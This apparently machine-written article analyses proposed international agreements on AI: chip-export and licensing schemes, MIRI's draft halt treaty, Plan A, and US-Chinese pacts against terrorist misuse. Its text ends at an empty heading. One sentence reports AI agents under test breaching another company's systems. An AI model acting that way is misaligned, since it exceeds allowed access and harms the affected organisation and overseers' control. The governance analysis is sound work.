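# Plurilateral compute treaties and narrow non-proliferation pacts for AI

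## What plurilateral and narrow agreements are, and how they differ from a global regime

Plurilateral compute treaties and narrow non-proliferation pacts are two proposed kinds of international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Under a plurilateral compute treaty, a group of more than two states, but not all states, would limit or license "compute", the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Under a narrow non-proliferation pact, states that may agree on little else would commit only to stopping specified dangerous items or capabilities from reaching new states or non-state groups. A typical item would be the trained parameters, or weights, of a model that can help a novice make a pathogen. Both are alternatives to a comprehensive global regime, which would set rules for all states and for AI risks in general, usually with a standing international body.

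### How many states, and how much they agree on

An agreement can be small in how many states join or in how much it covers, and people often call all such proposals "small" without distinguishing the two. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has nearly every state as a member but deals with one class of weapon, while the Council of Europe's AI convention has far fewer prospective members and a much wider subject. A scheme among a dozen allies to license large AI training runs would have few members but demand quite a lot of them. A pact between the United States and China on a single capability would be small in both ways, though with two parties it would be bilateral rather than plurilateral.

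In practice, deep cooperation is harder to achieve with a broader membership. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expect the deepest cooperation among economic and security allies, because a larger group of countries has less in common. They describe US-Chinese cooperation up to early 2025 as tentative and narrow, with its most concrete work on avoiding accidental conflict from autonomous weapons. This is why proposals for agreements among allies tend to include ambitious commitments, while proposals that include both the United States and China tend to cover only a few issues.

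### Restraint, denial and legal form

An agreement can restrain its own parties, for instance by forbidding them to train a model above a certain size without a licence. It can instead leave them free to build what they like but require them to deny it to everyone else. Verifying restraint requires learning what goes on inside a rival's data centres, while verifying denial is mostly a matter of tracking exports, thefts and leaks, and the parties share an interest in catching outsiders. A drawback of denial is that it openly divides states into those that may have the technology and those that may not. Some schemes combine restraint and denial. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would regulate AI at home and withhold the best chips from states that do not.

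The legal form is a separate choice. A treaty creates duties under international law, usually after domestic ratification, and normally includes a withdrawal clause. A political declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration that governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, creates no such duties. Coordinated export controls are a third form, in which governments keep their own laws and licensing offices but agree to maintain similar lists of controlled items. Belfield notes that the American controls on advanced chips of October 2022 began largely as a unilateral measure and that allies joined later.

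These instruments should not be ranked by strength, because a rule can be enforceable without being an international commitment. A company that breaks an export control can face prosecution, while a treaty can bind states but have nobody to enforce it. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) thought binding conventions were out of reach for many AI issues in the short and medium term, and expected declarations and norms to come first.

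### Why compute is the usual object of control

Building an advanced AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and people can move. Compute is easier for governments to control because it consists of machines that someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power.

Large installations are hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 AI chips (specialised processors for training and running large models), cost about $7 billion in hardware and drew 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports just over 60 very large AI data centres operating or under construction in July 2026, with capacity equal to about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. An inspector could visit that many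 sites, but most of the world's compute would be elsewhere.

Compute can also be counted. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a training run's compute is its total FLOP. Several governments settled on a threshold of about 10²⁶ FLOP, above which a developer has to report a run or submit to extra scrutiny. An Nvidia H100, the standard yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, and perhaps 40% of that in real use. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes roughly 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or 2.9 million chip-days, which is 30,000 H100s running for a little over three months. Analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" so that they can add up a mixed stock. Belfield concedes that regulating dangerous capabilities directly would be better, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it,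 while a compute figure is available beforehand.

Finally, compute is excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse to sell it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that chip production had become a binding constraint on the whole buildout and that new factories take years, which gives the US government more leverage over where each chip goes. In Belfield's view, buyers also cannot easily avoid controls by stockpiling, because each generation of chips soon falls behind the next. He estimates that roughly one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, so the controls need not touch ordinary electronics. Smuggling does weaken exclusion, however, and the research group Epoch AI gives a median estimate in *Geopolitics of AI* that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end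 of 2025.

All this concerns the training of a model. Once training ends, the model is a file, and if the developer releases it as an open-weight model, anyone can download and run it. Belfield accepts that the finished model is intangible but replies that the training run is physical. He also acknowledges that his proposals would be much less useful if performance stopped depending on ever larger training runs, or if better algorithms and distributed training let developers do without giant data centres.

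### From chip design to data centre

A company such as Nvidia, Google or Huawei designs the chip with specialised software. A factory then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, and for the most advanced designs it needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Other manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. A packaging plant joins processor and memory in one unit. Epoch AI tracks logic wafers, memory and advanced packaging separately because a shortage of any one can delay the rest. Assemblers then build the packaged chips into servers, and operators connect thousands of them with networking equipment in a data centre that supplies power and cooling. Many users rent time on chips from a cloud company instead of owning them.

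Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, Belfield reports, whereas each dual-use item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 worldwide. The group is made up of states that export nuclear technology. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. Belfield places the key firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and concludes that a chip agreement needs the active participation of only these five.

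The comparison is good but limited, because it counts firms only at the narrowest points of a long supply chain. *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, tracks 274 companies across North America, Europe and Asia. China also has its own chain, though a weak one. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Taiwan, which makes nearly all the chips, could hardly sign an ordinary treaty, because it is not a member of the United Nations and few states recognise it.

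Hosting a company's headquarters or a factory does not by itself give a country control over that part of the AI supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and record company headquarters separately from production sites. Switzerland has nine positions in the chain through companies headquartered there and one through activity on its territory. Vietnam has one through its own companies and four through activity on its territory. Drafters of a compute agreement have to decide whether headquarters or production location creates the duty, or a company could escape the rules by building abroad.

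### Who has the compute

The most common figures date from 2025. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China had 15%. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) adds 5% for the European Union. These shares come from a sample. Abecassis and colleagues show 1.08 million H100-equivalents in the United States, which implies a sample total of about 1.4 million, while Stanford HAI estimates the world's stock at 17.1 million.

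Epoch AI's newer estimate, of October 2026, uses customs records and data on domestic production. It places 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same release, adds that the American share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China's share is about 18% if one counts chips instead of performance. Because the two estimates use different methods, the drop from 15% to 10% does not show that China lost ground, but the ranking is the same in both. Ownership is about as concentrated as location. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

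### The global alternatives in late 2026

The United Nations has two bodies devoted to AI, and neither makes rules. The General Assembly established one of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. According to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's 40 experts write annual reports on non-military AI that inform policy without prescribing it. The panel's first thematic brief, in September 2026, examined an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The brief suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

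The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which governments "discuss international cooperation", according to the mandate quoted in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* by CADE, a civil-society project. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. No plurilateral group can match that attendance, but the participants have not yet agreed on what AI governance should look like. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, highlights a line in the co-chairs' summary that records continuing disagreement over how much AI governance should cover, what it should put first and which institutions should carry it out. The second session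 meets in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also lead intergovernmental talks on "common understandings" in time for a UN review that September.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, has gone further legally. Its 2024 framework convention on AI is a binding treaty that states outside Europe can also join. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it leaves out national defence and sets no limit on compute, so it offers little help to a government worried about a rival's next training run.

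The proposal closest to a full global regime is an "IAEA for AI", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses. Three founders of OpenAI suggested one in spring 2023 and the UN Secretary-General backed the idea, but Klein and Patrick judged within a year that the search for a single institution had faded. Critics said that states did not agree on the danger, that software is unlike uranium, and that the IAEA had failed. Belfield disputes all three points. His response to the first is the least convincing, because he finds that key governments largely agreed that advanced AI could threaten national security but admits in the same passage that scientists have reached no consensus. He also thinks the most likely version of such an agency would be plurilateral, consisting of American allies without China.

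The table sets out the usual design of each model. Individual proposals depart from it.

| | Plurilateral compute agreement | Narrow non-proliferation pact | Comprehensive global regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | A limited group, often allies or chip suppliers; others may join on conditions | The few states that have the capability, including rivals | All states |
| Scope | Large training runs, AI chips, big data centres | A short list of dangerous items or capabilities | AI risks in general, often with development and human rights |
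| Obligations | License or limit large runs at home; control chip exports | Keep the listed items from new states and non-state groups | Common standards, reporting, sharing of benefits |
| Verification | Chip registries, data-centre reports, possibly inspections | Intelligence, export records, exchange of warnings | A standing inspectorate in the strongest proposals; none in today's UN bodies |
| Non-parties | No access to advanced chips until they accept the rules | No access to the listed items, whatever rules they accept | Ideally none |
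| Exit | Formal notice, and probable loss of chip access | Easy: a party stops enforcing | Formal notice under a treaty; nothing to leave while states only talk |

### The case for and against starting small

The argument for starting small is largely that some states are indispensable and others can join later. Kerry and colleagues picture agreements growing outward from a core in concentric circles. In their example, military AI, no wider consensus is possible without the United States and China. Klein and Patrick add that a narrow coalition can move faster than a universal body and can pick members with the relevant capabilities. The IAEA's history lends some support, since Belfield points out that its first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 82% of recent AI compute ended up in territory under the jurisdiction of two governments,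 so waiting for the other 190 or so before limiting anything is hard to justify on grounds of coverage.

Opponents reply that a small group writes rules for everyone and answers only to itself. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) starts from the position that the UN must lead. Because AI is concentrated in the United States and China, Abecassis and colleagues write, other states must already either rely on American or Chinese systems, whose providers can degrade or cut off the service, or do without and fall behind. A chip cartel with a safety mandate would worsen their position, and Belfield expects importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent it. Klein and Patrick warn that overlapping clubs leave gaps, let governments choose whichever forum suits them and provoke rival institutions. China already has ambitions to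 build an alternative structure for AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

A coalition around compute may also have aims other than restraint. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies should pool their advantages to pull ahead, and Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on chip supply chains, aims to secure supply. Such groups could build the registries and shared controls that an agreement on limits would need, but they could equally convince China that any later limits are aimed at it. An agreement without China would exclude the state with the second-largest stock of compute and the strongest reason to make its own chips, though bringing China in would probably mean agreeing to much less.

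## Draft texts: agreements among some states to limit or license compute

The detailed proposals for a compute agreement come from academics, think tanks and campaigners, not governments. Most are essays or reports that describe what an agreement should contain, although one is drafted as fifteen numbered articles. They differ over whether to include China from the start. Some begin with the American allies that control the chip supply, and offer chips to other states in return for regulation. Others begin with the United States and China together. These are far more demanding, even though rivals usually agree on less, and some would ban all large training runs. Their writers assume that leaders will have come to fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and will sign terms that neither government would consider today.

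### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield models his Secure Chips Agreement on Article III of the NPT, which bars parties from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Members of his agreement would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that a new International AI Agency, the counterpart of the IAEA, had not found compliant.

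The agency would certify states, and each state would regulate its own companies. In Belfield's sketch of a domestic regime, a developer submits a risk assessment before a large training run, protects the model against theft and gives independent testers access before release. Large data centres report how much compute their customers use. A state that let these rules lapse would lose access to new chips until it restored the rules. Belfield worries about "compute havens", countries that attract developers by not regulating them, much as tax havens attract money.

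Belfield splits the work into four phases. Members would begin by giving each state-of-the-art chip a unique identity and recording its transfers in a registry, from the factory to its destruction. Producers, sellers and resellers would file the reports, and he thinks six companies would be enough at the start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Governments would also pool some aggregate information about large data centres and cloud jobs.

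In phase two, the registry becomes a chain of custody in which one company is responsible for each chip at any moment. If a chip turns up in the wrong country, the last recorded holder is accountable. Auditors would visit factories, suppliers and data centres at random. Checking a sample would be enough, because a large training run takes so many chips that diverting enough for one would leave a detectable shortfall. If 1% of registered chips were missing from their recorded locations, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. These checks cannot find chips that were never registered, so the factory records matter most.

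Phase three moves some of the control into the chip. Because members make all the latest chips, they could require certain features in every one:

- Location checks, in which a server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. A chip that is farther away than its owner declared answers late.
- Networking limits, which stop a buyer from joining thousands of chips into one training cluster. Members could sell limited chips to states that they would not trust with ordinary ones.
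- Remote enforcement, in which a chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate.
- Multiparty control, in which a large training run starts only after every designated party has approved it cryptographically.

Engineers would need years to develop these features without making the chips slower or less secure, so Belfield puts them in phase three. Members wait until phase four to tie chip exports to the agency's safeguards and refuse chips to states outside the agency.

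The first three phases strengthen existing export controls, and members could complete all three without accepting any international check on their own laboratories. Belfield sees this as an advantage, since governments will probably tighten the controls anyway and can decide about the rest later. A country subject to the controls might reasonably suspect that phase four will never happen. In response to the charge that the scheme would antagonise China, Belfield points out that current controls cut China off, whereas certification would offer it a way to regain access. But China would probably have no seat in the certifying agency, partly because of fears of espionage, so that opportunity would be limited.

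Another problem is that the penalty works mainly against importers. If the agency found American regulation inadequate, Taiwan would have to stop shipping chips to the United States and the Netherlands would have to stop supplying American factories, which both seem very unlikely to do.

Robert Trager and co-authors proposed jurisdictional certification in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) summarises the plan's main provisions. An International AI Organisation would set standards and certify states that meet them. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Inside each country, companies would need a licence to train models above a compute threshold, and cloud providers could refuse to serve anyone without one. The organisation could be part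 of the UN or independent.

Belfield's agreement threatens a state's supply of chips, while jurisdictional certification threatens its export market. This difference matters most for China, which could eventually make enough chips of its own to ignore Belfield's agreement but would still want to sell AI products abroad. But exclusion from a market hurts only if the market is large. Scholefield and colleagues think the incentive could be powerful if the leading AI states, such as the United States and China, adopted certification, which makes the plan less of a small-group scheme than it first appears. The plan also covers only civilian AI.

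O'Keefe (2024) models his proposal in *Chips for Peace* on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Eisenhower used the American lead in nuclear technology to make commitments about promoting its peaceful uses and reducing its dangers, and the speech led to the creation of the IAEA. O'Keefe argues that the United States and its democratic allies can lead in AI and use that lead similarly. As Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja (2024) describe the idea in *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*, these countries would regulate AI supply chains. The founding states and their means of control are therefore much the same as in Belfield's proposal, and so is the risk of antagonising China.

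### Treaties that need both Washington and Beijing

Scholefield and colleagues also drafted their own Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Two of them work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group. The treaty is conditional because crossing the compute threshold triggers scrutiny instead of a ban. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine each large model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute those customers use.

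The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and its drafters believe it can work only if the United States and China both join. They think trade and a share of AI's benefits are the most promising incentives to join, but none of the provisions they list deals with states that don't.

Scholefield and colleagues do not set a number for the threshold, which they leave to the safety institutes. Among the other proposals they survey, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹ FLOP, Trager and co-authors 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵, which is 10,000 times Miotti and Wasil's figure. Some writers use several thresholds. Tolga Bilge, for example, would allow only a joint international laboratory to train above 10²³ FLOP and would forbid even that laboratory to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory.

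The weak point of the conditional treaty is its trigger. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also note that an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so governments would have to accept one another's results. It is reasonable to ask this of Britain and Japan, but the United States and China would each have to trust the other's officials to stop their own country's best company, based on a test whose meaning experts dispute. When the proposal appeared, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese bodies together did similar work.

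Plan A initially avoids relying on such judgements by stopping everybody. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out the plan in a long scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (July 2026), the group thinks that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough for the world to prepare.

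*Executive summary*, by the pseudonymous blogger hardlyworking1, outlines a plan that begins with each country publicly declaring its computing infrastructure. The whole world then stops training new models for a time, probably under a rule that chips may only run existing models. Training resumes after long negotiations. The plan's writers reject a permanent halt because they expect it to collapse within years or decades, perhaps at a worse moment, and because each additional year gives a secret project more time to succeed.

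Plan A is meant to deter cheating rather than rely on trust. In *5 Plan A scenarios*, countries outside the deal would host the concentrated computing power while armed forces kept watch, so a government that broke the agreement could lose its newest computers. The plan also covers chips in consumer devices, which a cheater might collect in bulk. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that, under the plan, if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might need to cap it with tradable permits, have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI, or both.

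Plan A gives much less detail about who decides what. One critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, calls it half of a deal because it explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but provides no decision procedures. One of the plan's writers replied in a comment on the post that, beyond open research and the threat to each side's computers, countries would have to "muddle through" case by case. The writer said even this would improve on the status quo and invited better ideas. The critic has the stronger point, because a permanent ban needs few decisions once it is in force, whereas training is meant to resume under Plan A, so somebody must decide when, how fast and for whom. The United States and China would be most likely to disagree over those questions.

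### The MIRI draft

The most complete text is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI's leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, potentially decades.

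Any state could join the treaty, but its Executive Council would initially consist of only the United States and China. The council would act only by consensus and could expand if both countries agreed. It would appoint the head of a technical body that runs the system day to day, and each council member could veto that body's decisions. The two countries could also amend the treaty for everyone, while other parties could only send recommendations. Taiwan would declare itself bound without signing and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear safeguards through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

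*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version for a wider audience on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has almost the same technical limits but a very different governing structure. All parties vote in an annual conference, and a 15-member council decides most matters by majority. Five council seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states. This version resembles a traditional, comprehensive global treaty. The US-Chinese version would also cover all states, but the United States and China would control it. That arrangement suits those two states, which have most of the compute, but would probably offend nearly all the others.

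The limits apply to a training run's total compute:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval in advance and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without asking.
- Further training of a model that already existed when the treaty took effect is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

The ban would begin at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the common reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded that limit by mid-2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, used about three times the limit. They set the limit low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

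A limit on training means little if people can train in secret, so the draft also restricts hardware. Within 120 days, every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few hobbyists would notice. The number follows from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assume that a training run achieves half of that:

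16 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At this rate, the largest unmonitored cluster would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 625,000 seconds, or just over a week, but would have to run continuously for about 103 weeks to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP. With the more usual 16-bit format, at 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% use, these times lengthen to 18 days and five years. Miotti and Wasil's much lower limit of 10²¹ FLOP would take the same 16 chips only 17 hours under the faster assumptions, so a government enforcing it would have to monitor far smaller clusters.

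The draft is weaker on further training of old models. By the same arithmetic, 16 chips can reach its limit of 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it, so a small unmonitored group could do this. Ten groups with 16 chips each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time, if communication between them caused no delay. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their owners network them to work together, or if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection outside a data centre. It counts the chips' memory as well as their speed, which makes it harder to spread one model across many small sites.

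Hardware limits would still not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances general AI capabilities or undermines the treaty's verification, which they call unfortunate but necessary. The ban makes their draft considerably more intrusive than a treaty that covers only compute, because governments would have to interview researchers, track where they work and punish those who continued the banned research.

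For training runs in the monitored band, the US-Chinese version requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. They would see the code and data and check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. A French company training a medium-sized model would therefore need approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors. Under the book's version, the developer could proceed if the agency did not respond within 30 days, unless the agency had asked for more time. The agency would also keep what it learned confidential unless it found a violation, whereas under the US-Chinese version both governments would receive all the information.

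The host country must allow challenge inspections of suspected secret sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, and on a council of two, the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. This is probably the worst flaw in the text, because the two countries that most need to catch each other cheating would have to rely on routine monitoring, whistleblowers and their own spies. The book's version requires only a majority of 15, which removes the veto, but the United States and China would have to accept that other states can outvote them.

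### Selling to non-parties

The draft sorts chip exports by what the buyer could do with the goods and by whether the buyer's country has joined.

| Goods | Sales between parties | Sales to non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation and tracking |

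Chipmaking equipment gets stricter treatment than chips because AI chips are useful for only a few years, but a factory can produce them for many. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, buy the machinery, build its own supply chain and then leave. The council would assess that risk before approving any sale of equipment, even to a party to the agreement. It could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips so that no country builds up enough capacity for a rapid push in AI development.

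The bottom row is broader than it looks because "advanced" covers any chip made on a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Belfield's agreement would not restrict these chips, but under the MIRI draft a country that stayed outside the treaty would need a foreign body's permission to import much of its everyday electronics. This is a strong reason to join, but it would also make the treaty look less like arms control and more like an embargo on countries that refuse to join.

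Non-parties could still rent AI chips inside member countries, where inspectors would monitor the chips, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could withdraw this access too. If a non-party worked towards superintelligence anyway, the treaty would authorise "protective actions", which begin with sanctions and may extend to cyberattacks, seizure of hardware and military strikes on data centres. Members promise not to treat such actions as aggression, but this would do little to contain a conflict with a non-party that has nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, because the non-party has made no such promise. A state that leaves the treaty must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it remains subject to protective actions afterwards.

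### Whether a halt can start small

Scher and colleagues believe that a halt limited to a few states would fail. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A US-Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next country reached the same point, after which the halt would only have changed which country led.

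In an essay about non-parties, MIRI adds less obvious ways for outsiders to weaken a treaty. Talented researchers could move abroad, and a few would be enough to matter. Member governments could hide forbidden work in a friendly non-member state. Unregulated companies could undercut regulated ones, which would then lobby their own governments against joining. Monitoring outsiders also costs most at first, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the bill, which discourages small countries from joining early.

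The same essay nevertheless concludes that an agreement could survive partial adoption. It argues that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control almost all the machinery for making advanced AI chips, so outsiders could not replace their chips as they wore out or became obsolete. Members could offer newcomers supervised computing power and technical help, and ban imports of AI services from countries that refused to join, making it more isolating and expensive to stay outside as membership grew.

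These positions are compatible only if the small group includes certain states, because the plan depends more on which states join than on how many. MIRI considers it vital to include countries with very large numbers of advanced chips. The plan also depends on chips remaining necessary for AI development. MIRI accepts that research outside the coalition could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in compute, though it expects this would take a country short of chips many years.

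How much outsiders matter also depends on how much members give up. Under a licensing scheme such as Belfield's, members keep training large models and lose only some time and money to regulation, so they can tolerate a rival outside the agreement for quite a while. Under a halt, members give up all further progress, and any outsider that continues will overtake them. This largely explains why the most demanding drafts insist on including China and treat non-parties so harshly.

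### How a treaty could break down inside a signatory

All these drafts treat states largely as single actors that sign and then comply. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises this assumption in Plan A, where an alarmed president quickly brings the laboratories into line, reorganises the country's computing infrastructure and commits it to a decade of inspections. Friedman objects that winning an election does not give a president the inspectors, budgets or legal powers the plan assumes. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and money, and courts hear claims about property and constitutional rights. Federal agencies have overlapping powers, and individual US states influence energy and construction. A formal treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

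The objection is even stronger against the MIRI draft, whose 120-day deadline would apply to every owner of more than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes. This requires compensation, and the companies concerned are among the richest in the world and could fight the government in court. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought a government frightened enough to make a deal with China might take over the AI companies themselves. That would make inspections easier to arrange, but it would give the government a direct interest in the technology it had promised to restrain.

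Belfield's agreement is less vulnerable to American politics at first, because export controls already exist and have support in both parties. The difficulty comes in phase four, when the United States would have to regulate its own developers to an international agency's satisfaction.

In China, the likely problem is that regulators answer to party-led ministries and local officials benefit from the investment and prestige that a leading AI company brings. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local industry, and stopped only when the central government sent its own inspectors. A treaty that relies on independent national regulators, or on reports from local data centres, would be vulnerable to the same behaviour even if leaders in Beijing wanted to comply.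 Civil nuclear power offers a more encouraging model. Chinese nuclear regulators are no more independent of the party, but IAEA inspectors visit civil facilities alongside them. This suggests that a compute treaty with China should depend less on the regulator's independence and more on foreigners being able to count the chips themselves.

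## Draft texts: narrow pacts to keep dangerous AI from spreading

Under a narrow non-proliferation pact, the parties could keep training any models they liked, without foreign inspectors in their laboratories. The proposals so far are strategy papers and essays rather than treaty texts like the MIRI draft, so a drafter would have to assemble the obligations from several of them.

### Why rivals might agree

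Most arms control requires each party to give up some advantage over the other, but denying a capability to outsiders need not. Suppose the United States and China both have models that could guide a competent biologist through making a pandemic virus. If each keeps its model from a terrorist group, neither gains an advantage over the other, and both avoid a pandemic that neither could keep out of its territory. Political scientists have used much the same logic to model nuclear non-proliferation as collusion between superpowers.

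The logic is weaker if only one country has the capability, because the other would be promising to withhold something it is still trying to get. It is also weaker if the outsider is an ally or a good customer. Most proposals start with terrorists because they are usually neither. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) by GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, issued a joint statement calling for cooperation against non-state misuse of bioscience, including its overlap with AI (NTI, 2026).

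In January 2026, Brookings published four essays by members of an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security. The American and Chinese writers want different things. Kyle Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, one of the American essays, proposes common safety guidelines for deployed models, so that a terrorist refused by an American model cannot switch to a laxer Chinese one. The two governments would also share information about people who try to misuse models, including examples of their prompts, and set up hotlines. A hotline would help if, for example, a criminal group attacked one country and made the other look responsible.

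Michael O'Hanlon supports these ideas but doubts they are enough. Biological laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control easier, and he thinks such efforts will probably succeed only if the major powers stop turning advanced technologies against one another. His essay ends by calling for a settlement between China and Taiwan, which would be hard to achieve through an AI agreement.

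On the Chinese side, Qi Haotian agrees that cooperation is feasible but says it should address specific misuses, such as AI-assisted hacking or pathogen design, proceed in small steps, and leave room for economic development. Qi opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities and wants cooperation to help poorer countries develop their own ability to manage the risks. Zheng Lefeng considers a bilateral arrangement necessary but far from sufficient. Zheng would avoid "comprehensive technology denial regimes" and have the two countries agree on red lines for the most catastrophic uses. They would then take these to the United Nations, where they might grow into a broadly representative non-proliferation regime.

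The American essays mostly describe something two governments could do by themselves, while both Chinese writers treat it as a step towards something wider. The Chinese writers also seem more willing to accept rules against particular uses than rules about who may have the technology. This matters for a pact because limits on chip exports and open-weight releases are largely of the second kind.

### What the parties would promise

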